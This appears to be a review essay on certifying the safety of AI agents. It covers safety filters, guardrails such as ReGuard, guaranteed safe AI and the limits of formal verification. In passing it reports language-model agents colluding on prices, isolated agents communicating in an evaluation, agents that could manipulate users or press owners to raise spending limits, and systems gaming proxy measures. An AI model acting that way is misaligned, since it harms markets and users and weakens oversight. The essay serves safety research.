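| Chance that the context stays the same | DQN, no constraints | DQN, forecast constraints | PPO, no constraints | PPO, forecast constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0555 | 0.0021 | 0.0544 | 0.0021 |
| 85% | 0.0990 | 0.0074 | 0.1095 | 0.0031 |
| 50% | 0.1912 | 0.0095 | 0.1656 | 0.0020 |

More frequent switches roughly tripled the collision rates of unconstrained learners, while the constraints kept every rate below 1%. In another comparison, which tested the effect of each part of the system at a 70% chance of no switch, the collision rate averaged over the two algorithms was 17.52% without constraints, 6.72% with a fixed constraint, 2.74% with constraints matched to the current context, and 0.21% with the full system. Much of the improvement therefore came from recognising current conditions. This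 makes sense because the switches are random, so a forecast can give the probability of a switch but not its timing.

*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) addresses the separate question of whether an agent can keep up with a change. Its method compares the size of a forecast change with the largest changes from which the agent has safely recovered. If the forecast change is larger, the system tightens its safety threshold in advance. For example, if the agent has recovered from changes of up to size 2 and the forecast is 3, the ratio of forecast to past change is 1.5, and the system allows less risk until the ratio falls.

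In the merging task, the full system reduced the share of unsafe time steps in the 1,000 steps after a switch from 6.9% to 4.4%. A version that only filtered actions, without changing the learning objective, scored 5.1% but did better than the full system on the worst bursts of violations and over longer periods. The measure is weak evidence about recovery from a single change, because the context in this experiment had a 50% chance of switching at every time step, so each 1,000-step window contained about 500 further switches. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the windows can overlap with later switches.

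The system in the paper on adaptive safety constraints combines context and adjustment speed with a running safety allowance. A car with 2 units of allowance left for 100 steps may use about 0.02 per step, and less when it forecasts danger. Under strong changes, the number of violations fell from 165.10 without constraints to 4.76 with fixed constraints and 1.55 with the full system. The reward also fell, from 177.56 to 119.48 and 109.70, respectively. The system reads the current context directly from the simulator, which a real car couldn't do, and its safety argument relies on the assumption that change is bounded over its planning period.

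### Remembering old conditions

An agent that adapts to new conditions may forget how to stay safe in the old ones. This would matter if a car adjusted to another fleet's new software and then met a vehicle still running the old version. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated robots that lose a leg and later get it back, and with a robot arm that must not tip over a coffee mug. Existing methods generally failed to both stay within the safety limits and remember earlier tasks. The agents were told when each change happened, but another company's robot may not announce its changes.

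*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) presents a method that provably prevents this kind of forgetting. The method calculates a region of neural-network parameters in which every policy is safe on the original task, and moves the parameters back into that region if a learning step takes them outside it. In small grid worlds, the agent could learn a new task without losing its certified safety on the old one. The guarantee doesn't cover safety on the new task, so at the doorway, A's policy could remain safe with the old B but be dangerous with the new B.

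### Scripted switches and adaptive opponents

In all the merging experiments, a script changes the traffic conditions regardless of what the car has learned. The results therefore support these methods for changes with an outside cause, such as rush hour or fog. They don't show what happens when other drivers learn that the car has become more cautious and start to cut in.

A harder version of the benchmark would replace the script with a second learner that retrains on its encounters with the car. Researchers could give this learner an ordinary goal, such as merging quickly, and compare the number of collisions with the number under a script that makes equally large changes at random times. If collisions rise only with the second learner, the system can handle changes of that size, but not when they respond to its behavior.

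## Proposals to certify AI agents that deal with people

Several groups of researchers want general-purpose AI agents, which may give advice, shop or write software, to have the kind of guarantee that engineers seek for robots. A self-driving car's safety filter works with positions and speeds, which these agents lack. The car's failure set consists mostly of collisions, whereas much of the harm a general-purpose agent can do happens through a person who acts on its output.

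### Why the methods might carry over

The worst-case game needs a state, a set of actions for each side, a rule for how the state changes and a failure set, none of which has to be physical. The problem it solves also comes up in conversation, where a harmless-looking step can make later harm hard to avoid. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot says to put a bowl in the microwave, the child may pick a metal one. A filter that checks each sentence for harmful content would allow that advice.

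Bajcsy and Fisac argue that control theory and AI research each have what the other lacks. Control engineers can analyse the feedback between a machine and a person, but they have relied on hand-built models of people that ignore context. Language models contain much information about how people talk and behave, but their developers lack a mature way to analyse where a long interaction may lead.

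Nobody has to understand the model underneath a safety filter, as is also the case for robots that run on large learned models. The filter could also improve as AI does, because a better language model can recognise more hazards and simulate users more realistically.

### A game between an AI system and its user

Bajcsy and Fisac define safety as meeting a person's critical needs at all times. They treat these needs as hard constraints, separate from the preferences that an AI system tries to satisfy. The failure set therefore includes states in which the user is injured, financially ruined or psychologically harmed.

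The AI system can't observe most of this directly. It has an internal state z, which for a chatbot could be the network's encoding of the conversation so far. This state stands in for the physical state in the robotics game. It also carries the system's uncertainty about the world and the user, as the belief did in *Deception Game*. In the notation used for robots, the equation becomes

V(z) = min{ g(z), max_u min_{b ∈ B(z)} E[V(z′)] }

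Here u is the AI system's output, b is the user's next action, and g(z) is the system's estimate of the margin to failure. The user is treated as a virtual adversary who picks the most harmful action in the predicted action bound B(z), which contains everything the user might plausibly do given what the system knows.

A designer can narrow the bound, for example by excluding actions that the user knows to be harmful. A warning can then change which actions the bound must include. Before the chatbot warns a child about metal, the bound must include the possibility that the child microwaves a metal bowl. Once the child has understood the warning, the bound can exclude that action.

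E is an average over what the system may observe next, so the equation is weaker than a strict worst-case requirement. Suppose the next observation leads to a V of 1 nine times in ten and −5 otherwise. The average is 0.4, so the action counts as safe even though it leads to failure one time in ten.

Somebody also has to specify the failures. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest four sources:

- rules that society and the designers set in advance
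- common sense extracted from a language model
- direct feedback, such as a user mentioning a severe allergy
- needs that the system infers from a user's behaviour

As anecdotal evidence for the second source, they showed GPT-4 a conversation in which a chatbot helped a user make popcorn in a microwave. GPT-4 pointed out that the bowl might not be microwave-safe.

### The theorem and its premises

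The filter pairs a monitor with a fallback policy, as a robot's does. The theorem says that the filtered system will never enter its inferred failure set, whatever the underlying model proposes, if three premises hold:

1. The monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback policy could still keep the user safe after a given output.
2. The interaction starts in a state from which the fallback policy can keep the user safe.
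3. The user always acts within the predicted action bound.

The proof works one step at a time, as it does for robots. If an output fails the check, the system uses the fallback, which the previous check showed to work. The fallback doesn't have to be good, but a poor one makes the filter intervene more often.

As in the robotics game, users can learn or bluff within the bound without invalidating the proof. But the inferred failure set contains only the states in which the system itself recognises possible harm, so the theorem doesn't exclude harm that the system fails to recognise. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a chatbot that produces a racist remark and can't detect its effect on the user.

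They also expect learned components to limit designers to statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. This limit applies to the first premise, because nobody can yet prove that a neural network correctly predicts the course of a conversation.

### A guardrail that recovers

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) describes the first implementation, ReGuard, which Bajcsy and Fisac supervised. Most guardrails for language models block outputs that look dangerous. Pandya and colleagues argue that refusing to act can itself cause harm, for example when an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle.

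ReGuard is a small language model with about a billion parameters. A language model normally scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word) by how well it fits the text. ReGuard was retrained so that each score instead estimates how close the agent will come to failure if it outputs that token and then acts as safely as it can. If even the best score is negative, ReGuard predicts that failure is unavoidable. The same scores provide both the monitor and the fallback. ReGuard learned them by trial and error in simulators that reported real outcomes, such as the distance to an obstacle.

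In the first test, a simulated car moved at constant speed past two round obstacles. ReGuard received a written description of the car's position and surroundings and chose whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. Each system in the table drove the car on its own.

| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with full access to the car's state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
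| Similar model trained on a language model's safety ratings | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came fairly close to the filter with full access, so it lost little by working from text. The model trained on ratings did poorly, which suggests that much of ReGuard's advantage came from learning from real outcomes. The GPT models had no special training for the task, and GPT-5 ran with little reasoning, so their scores don't show how well newer general models would do.

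The monitor was less reliable than one would expect from the success rate. It flagged only 56% of the proposed actions from which ReGuard's fallback could not recover. It overestimated the fallback's ability to recover, so the theorem's first premise did not hold.

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a filter over three other language models without retraining it, and ReGuard achieved the highest success rate with all three. For comparison, they trained a version of LlamaGuard, a well-known guardrail, to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate crash. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because it could end the simulation just before a crash. Giving it a recovery policy hardly helped, because it detected danger too late for the car to recover.

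### Eight shopping carts

In the second test, set in an online shop, the agent started with an overfull cart and could remove up to five items before checkout, when the total had to be under $50.

An invented cart shows why this requires looking ahead. It contains items costing $30, $25, $20, $15, $10, $9, $8 and $7, for a total of $124. Removing the five most expensive leaves $24, so V is 50 − 24 = 26. If the agent instead starts with the cheapest items, V falls to 16 after two removals and 5 after three. A fourth cheap removal leaves $90 in the cart. With one removal left, the lowest total the agent can reach is $60, so V is −10. A filter must therefore intervene before the fourth cheap removal, even though every removal brings the total closer to the budget.

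ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, while the small model it was built from succeeded with five. A difference of two carts is too small to be reliable. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven without any training for the task, so a model's general capability may be enough to handle constraints as familiar as a budget.

### Advice to a simulated driver

The third test comes closest to the case of an AI agent that deals with people. ReGuard could not steer the car, so it had to write advice to a driver simulated by another language model. One version of the driver had no special instructions, and the other followed advice only if it seemed particularly urgent.

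| Simulated driver | Success without ReGuard | Success with ReGuard | Steps at which ReGuard intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 44.9% | 64.2% | 62.1% |
| Heeds only urgent advice | 26.4% | 41.6% | 72.4% |

The share of trips that failed fell from 54.7% to 25.4% for the driver with no special instructions, but only from 67.8% to 57.1% for the other driver.

The researchers put the correct action in ReGuard's prompt, so the test mainly measured how well ReGuard could get the driver to comply. In a separate comparison, with advice at every step, the untrained small model reached 82.4% with the first driver and ReGuard reached 84.9%. The gap was wider with the driver who wanted urgency (42.9% versus 53.3%). In one example, ReGuard stressed the danger of an obstacle and wrote the recommended action in capital letters.

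Both drivers were fixed language models, so neither learned during the test. A real driver who received urgent warnings at 72% of steps might soon ignore them, as pedestrians might with a robot that keeps beeping. Bajcsy and Fisac also warn that methods for steering an interaction could be misused to manipulate users.

ReGuard's equation also leaves out the adversary. It maximises over the agent's outputs but doesn't minimise over the user's possible actions, so the driver's habits are part of the transition model, like the pedestrian's in an ordinary MDP. Pandya and colleagues say they offer no formal guarantee and suggest adding a statistical one afterwards with conformal prediction. That guarantee would cover the simulated driver used in the test, but covering real drivers would require training against an adversarial user and justifying a bound on what that user may do.

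### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal would prove an AI system safe against an explicit model of the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

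They argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. A million safe miles may prove little about a self-driving car if human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to understand, and note that such a model would amount to a general AI. They propose giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person, some of which may be random, and requiring the specification to hold for every behaviour in the set.

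In the slow-car example, the world model might allow for people stepping out on 0 to 40% of approaches. If 5% of step-outs end in a collision, the certificate would give a collision risk of at most 2% per approach. It would remain valid if people moved from one end of the range to the other, but not if they began stepping out on 55% of approaches. This extends the action bound to whole patterns of behaviour and their probabilities.

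A designer can use strict models for sensors and brakes and looser ones for people. In an example about self-driving cars, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold while the car is driving. If they don't, the car switches to a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions and has weaker guarantees.

The certificate can also allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. An agent that works unattended for days would need a very accurate world model.

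Specifications become harder to write as an agent's job gets broader. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice needs a definition of harm and a detailed model of what happens when someone follows the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend starting with narrower guarantees, such as a proof that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens.

They expect AI to do much of the work of finding proofs. People wouldn't have to trust the AI that found a proof, because a simple program of a few hundred lines can check it. To the objection that the world is too complex to model, they reply that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate prediction is possible. (Whether anyone could check such a model is a separate question.)

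### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple also led the best-funded attempt to put this into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a UK government funding body. The current director, Ammann, says there that the original 2024 plan aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

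In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that it was stopping the programme's strand to develop specialised AI for this workflow. Dalrymple explained that general models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. Ammann reports that the £18 million set aside for that strand went to tools for writing and checking proofs.

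ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications (software that controls physical processes) and made cybersecurity the priority. The first-round projects continued. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains and began working with companies on applications.

By May 2026, Ammann thought countries were less likely to agree on a gatekeeper in time, and the programme had turned to making society more resilient to AI. It invited teams to build and verify security-critical software or to attack it, with a deadline of 1 July 2026. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

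This change moves the programme away from predicting people. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. An attacker can send a firewall any sequence of bits, and a proof can cover all of them. The action bound is then complete, so learning doesn't help the attacker get outside it, though attackers can still exploit hardware that doesn't behave as the proof assumes. In an earlier US programme, verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

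No comparable list exists of everything a person might do after getting advice from an AI agent. Ammann does list robots in human environments as a possible later application, and describes systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup.

### World models that adapt

A proof about a fixed world model becomes outdated when the world changes. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes that agents keep verifying their world models as they learn. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. It has four parts:

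- The agent's reward comes from a formal specification, such as "eventually deliver the package and never collide".
- Verification continues during learning, and the verifier can reject a risky change of policy.
- The agent keeps estimating how far its world model can be trusted in each situation.
- In unfamiliar situations, a language model writes a new world model as a short program, and the verifier checks it and returns any counterexamples for the next attempt.

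Delgrange illustrates this with a delivery robot in a warehouse. The robot has trained in the main corridor and finds a shortcut that its world model classifies as safe. But the robot has rarely been there, and its model doesn't account for the forklifts. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has more data about it.

One way to decide this is to accept a new policy only if it is better under every world model consistent with the data. If the robot has used the shortcut ten times without meeting a forklift, the true chance of meeting one could still be as high as 26% per trip, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the robot would need about 3,000 trips without an encounter.

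That calculation fails if the forklift drivers learn that the robot always gives way and start using the shortcut more often. Delgrange's verifier could withdraw the certificate once new data revealed the change, but the robot would already have been meeting the forklifts by then. To prevent this, the set of possible world models would have to include drivers who respond to the robot, with some limit on how strongly they respond.

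## Objections to certificates for AI agents in open environments

An engineer could look for a limit on how strongly forklift drivers respond to a warehouse robot, since forklifts have a top speed and the drivers are a known group. But an AI agent that gives advice or writes emails deals with strangers, who can use its messages however they like. Critics argue that no certificate can cover such an agent. Only one of their main claims is a theorem; the rest are arguments about what anyone can model, and defenders of guaranteed safe AI concede some of them.

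### What a theorem rules out

*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) models an agent and its environment as taking turns, with the agent choosing each action based on the whole history so far. A rulebook sorts histories into good and bad. It must forbid something and always leave the agent at least one permitted action. Jilk proved that no general procedure can determine, for every agent's program, whether that agent will always follow the rulebook.

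The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem applies because some agents always obey the rulebook and others don't.

This rules out a universal checker, but not a proof about a particular agent. An agent that never does anything, for example, is easy to verify. Jilk also describes a safety filter, called a "deontological governor", that checks each proposed action and blocks any that the rules don't allow. Engineers could verify it once by hand, and it wouldn't have to change whenever the agent learned something.

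Jilk gives an argument, though not a proof, against relying on such a filter. The rules cover actions, but people care about consequences, and predicting those requires models of physics, psychology and society. For example, the rule "never kill a human" could be written as a list of forbidden methods, but the list will always miss some. It could instead be written as a ban on causing a death, but then somebody has to define "cause".

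Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, illustrates the same gap with the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect code would leave about 80% of the risk in place.

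Dickson also accuses advocates of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied online that a safety specification can itself include probabilities of harm. Ammann, a co-author of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, makes a similar point in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A proof might show, for instance, that a machine part has at most a 1% chance of overheating. Ammann adds that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit. Both replies address the complaint about certainty, but neither includes a method for establishing a 1% bound on what people do.

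### No speed limit on what people do with a message

The worst-case game for cars limits the pedestrian's actions by how fast people can move, but nothing comparable limits what people do with a message. As Dickson points out, someone who gets a reply from a chatbot might post it on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger. The chatbot's developers can't tell whose minds they would have to model.

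Suppose an agent answers emails for a pharmacy, and its action bound includes everything a customer might do. A customer could take a double dose after reading "your order is ready" or after getting no answer. In the worst case every output, including silence, leads to a failure, so the safety filter can't allow any of them, which is the frozen robot problem again.

The designer must therefore leave out some responses, and no law of physics determines which. Leaving out only very unlikely ones doesn't help much for a widely used agent. If the agent holds 10 million conversations a day, a response with a one-in-a-million chance per conversation will occur about ten times a day, and there may be thousands of such responses.

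*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes this dilemma for self-driving cars. Formal verification has worked well for systems such as device drivers, where the boundary between the system and its surroundings is clear. Engineers can then safely use a model that allows more behaviour than could occur. In rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and a model that allows too much behaviour produces so many spurious failures that verification becomes useless.

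The best reply is that an imprecise model can still be correct and useful. Ammann gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees.

The dispute over synthetic DNA shows how this might work. Dickson argues that proving a virus harmless would require simulating an entire human body of 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann answers that one could instead check whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, but such errors don't undermine a safety guarantee.

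Ammann, a leading defender of certificates, largely agrees with the critics about agents that mainly talk to people. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone would produce a sound model of human psychology. In the post, Ammann accepts that natural language is probably too open for a formal safety specification, and that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. Ammann recommends it for things like power grids and supply chains.

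Dickson argued that building the model and writing the specification are harder than finding proofs. AI has since become much better at finding proofs, as Dickson expected, but this doesn't answer the objection.

A designer who has to guess can at least check the guess while the system is running. Seshia and colleagues recommend choosing assumptions that are sufficient to guarantee safety and that the machine can monitor. In the discussion of Ammann's post, even a commenter who called the hope of useful sound models "risible" thought monitoring was an excellent idea. Monitoring works well for a car, which can detect a driver starting to swerve and may still have time to brake. But a chatbot can't detect what happens to its advice after the user copies it into an email.

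### Participants who arrive after certification

An agent on the open internet keeps meeting people, tools and other agents that its designers never tested it with, whereas a warehouse operator can list every robot in the building.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) show how agents that are sound on their own can fail together. They trained one language model on American driving conventions, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they move left. When the two models shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and newer ones might agree on a side first if they had time to communicate. But better driving skills wouldn't solve the problem, because each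 model was following its own rules correctly.

The number of participants also matters. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), language models run competing firms over many rounds of a simulated market. The paper compares their prices with a competitive benchmark, the Nash equilibrium of a single round. Three agents that valued future profits charged 36% more than the benchmark, four charged 11% more, and five charged 3% more. A regulator who tested the market with five sellers would find little wrong, but prices could rise by about a third if two of them later left.

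The type of agent also mattered. When a patient agent faced a short-sighted one, prices were only about 10% above the benchmark. Language models couldn't sustain coordination with sellers that used Q-learning, an older trial-and-error method.

These percentages don't carry over to other markets. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms chose how much to produce instead of what to charge, and average prices were 12% to 32% above the benchmark. The four largest firms, which held 95% of the market, kept prices up by producing less.

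Letting agents talk to each other can also change the result. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three sellers could exchange messages, and nobody told them to cooperate. In one experiment, a seller would try a higher price and the others would quickly follow. In another, they agreed to fix prices from the start.

In the cases without an explicit agreement, no seller has to do anything that looks wrong in isolation. The same was true of the two robots at the doorway, whose separate certificates were both correct.

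A regulator could respond by changing the rules of the market instead of predicting who will join it. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested three ways of doing this:

- A warning in the agents' instructions lowered prices but left them above the benchmark.
- Deducting expected legal damages from profits brought prices close to the benchmark, even under the instructions that had produced the highest prices.
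- Adding a seller that set prices at random pushed them below the benchmark for a market with such a seller.

The damages rule works only if the sellers care about profit, but the regulator doesn't need to know who they are. Garra calls the evidence preliminary.

A designer could also try to keep newcomers out, but this relies on the assumption that isolation will hold, which can fail. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the independent evaluator METR found that supposedly isolated AI agents in a July evaluation had communicated and acted together.

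Certificates could also expire. Ammann suggests approving a system for a limited time, after which it must be reapproved or switch to a safe mode. A shorter period gives newcomers less time to cause trouble, but they can still arrive before it ends.

Certifying the newcomers would help only if an agent could check their certificates. Dickson objects that a user on the internet can't tell whether the system at the other end is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication, backed by hardware that nobody has tampered with. Authentication could establish which system an agent is dealing with, but not how the two will behave together.

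### When everyone uses the same agent

Pedestrians have a reason to step out in front of cars that always yield. A widely used AI agent could change the behaviour of a whole economy in a similar way.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market where some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. If agents like these did much of the world's shopping, businesses would have good reason to answer instantly and spend less on the product. A certificate based on today's sellers would then no longer describe the market. The businesses' response is a prediction, not an experimental result.

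Some problems appear only when many people use the same agent, so a trial with one user would never reveal them. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Suppose the town has 20 restaurants with 50 tables each. One user's assistant takes 20 of the 1,000 tables, which hardly matters. With 50 users, the assistants take every table in town, although their users need only 50.

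Copies of an agent can also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of making a serious error on any day. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in ten million. If the agents share a flaw that the same piece of news sets off, all 1,000 could fail together on one day in a thousand. The average is one error per day in both cases, so a certificate that limits only the average would permit both or neither.

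Hammond and colleagues warn that reliance on a few underlying models could amplify events like the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies found that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances but didn't cause it.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that designers should assume such shifts will happen, because powerful AI will create new situations. As with pedestrians, a certificate that allowed for these shifts would need a limit on how strongly people respond to the agent.

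Hammond and colleagues suggest slowing the feedback. Regulators could limit how often and how much companies update their agents, or pause interactions when behaviour crosses a threshold. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices move too sharply, without needing to know what any trader is thinking. These measures protect against sudden crashes, but not against habits that change slowly over a year.

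### Harm that nobody can measure directly

A car can measure its distance from a pedestrian, but there is no such measurement for whether an agent has manipulated someone, and the person may not know whether it happened. This makes it hard even to say which states belong in the failure set.

It is hard to define the behavior a certificate should rule out. Dickson notes that a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, so checking whether each statement is true isn't enough. Dalrymple and colleagues consider forbidding an AI system to give advice it believes is harmful, but enforcing that rule would require a reliable way to read the system's beliefs. They also warn against relying on a measurable substitute for harm, because a system may learn to score well on the substitute while still doing harm.

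Suppose a company measures manipulation by counting complaints, and one in 1,000 users complains. If one in ten manipulated users notices and complains, the true rate of manipulation is 1%. If the agent becomes more skilful and only one in 100 notices and complains, the same number of complaints corresponds to a true rate of 10%. Conformal prediction can't correct for this because it needs the true outcomes of past cases for calibration.

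One answer is to avoid open conversation with the most capable systems. Ammann presents guaranteed safe AI partly as a way to get useful work from systems that may be too good at exploiting human psychology to talk to directly. Such a system would submit a solution to a precisely stated problem, with proofs that the solution is correct and that no other exists. It could only give that solution or decline to answer, so it would have almost no way to hide a message to the reader.

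This would greatly restrict manipulation, but few everyday tasks have only one correct answer. Ammann would allow a weaker version that limits the system's freedom to choose among solutions. The commenter who asked about human psychology also wanted to know how much economically valuable work would fit within such limits. An agent that negotiates a contract or comforts a patient must be able to choose its words.

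### Guarantees that need no model of people

Some guarantees limit what the agent itself can do, so they don't require predictions about anybody else. Suppose a shopping agent may spend at most $200 a day. Its payment software keeps a running total S, which starts at zero each morning, and approves a payment p only if

S + p ≤ 200

S is still at most 200 after every approved payment. The proof assumes nothing about the sellers, so it holds even if they lie, learn, collude or have only just arrived. A worst-case guarantee is possible here because the failure is defined by a number in the software's own records.

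Some of the technology for this already exists. Bansal and colleagues mention Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses cryptographically signed "mandates" to handle payments by agents. Dalrymple and colleagues list similar guarantees for computers, such as a machine that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or AI hardware that stops working after a set time.

People on both sides of the debate support verifying software for jobs like this. Dickson wants more of it for AI systems that run power plants and water treatment. Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* criticises the broader proposals, generally supports using AI to build verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work.

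The limit has to cover every way the agent can spend money. An agent that signs a $10,000 contract has committed its owner to far more than $200, even if no payment is due today. If it can start ten copies of itself with a $200 limit each, the copies can spend $2,000 in total. Jilk considers a similar problem, in which agents build successors, and suggests requiring every successor to use the same governor. A single limit shared by all the copies would serve the same purpose here.

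Even a limit that works for each user may allow a large total loss. If a million people use the agent and a shared flaw makes every copy waste its full $200 allowance, they lose $200 million in a day.

Permissions guarantee only what an agent does directly. An agent that can read a calendar but not edit it can't delete a meeting, whatever anyone tells it to do, but it can still email a colleague and ask them to delete it. Any wider claim would require predicting the colleague's response.

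Hammond and colleagues also recommend tools for undoing what agents do. If a system keeps a copy of every file for 30 days, the owner can recover anything the agent deletes in that time. Undoing an action becomes harder once other people have acted on it. A company can cancel an order before the supplier sees it, but perhaps not after the lorry has left, and cancelling an email is no use once someone has read it. A designer can therefore hold messages and orders for an hour before sending them, so that the owner can cancel them before anyone outside sees them.

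How well a spending limit works also depends on who can change it. An agent that can't spend more than $200 may persuade its owner to raise the limit. The designer could delay every increase by 24 hours to give the owner time to reconsider, but the owner may be just as convinced the next day.
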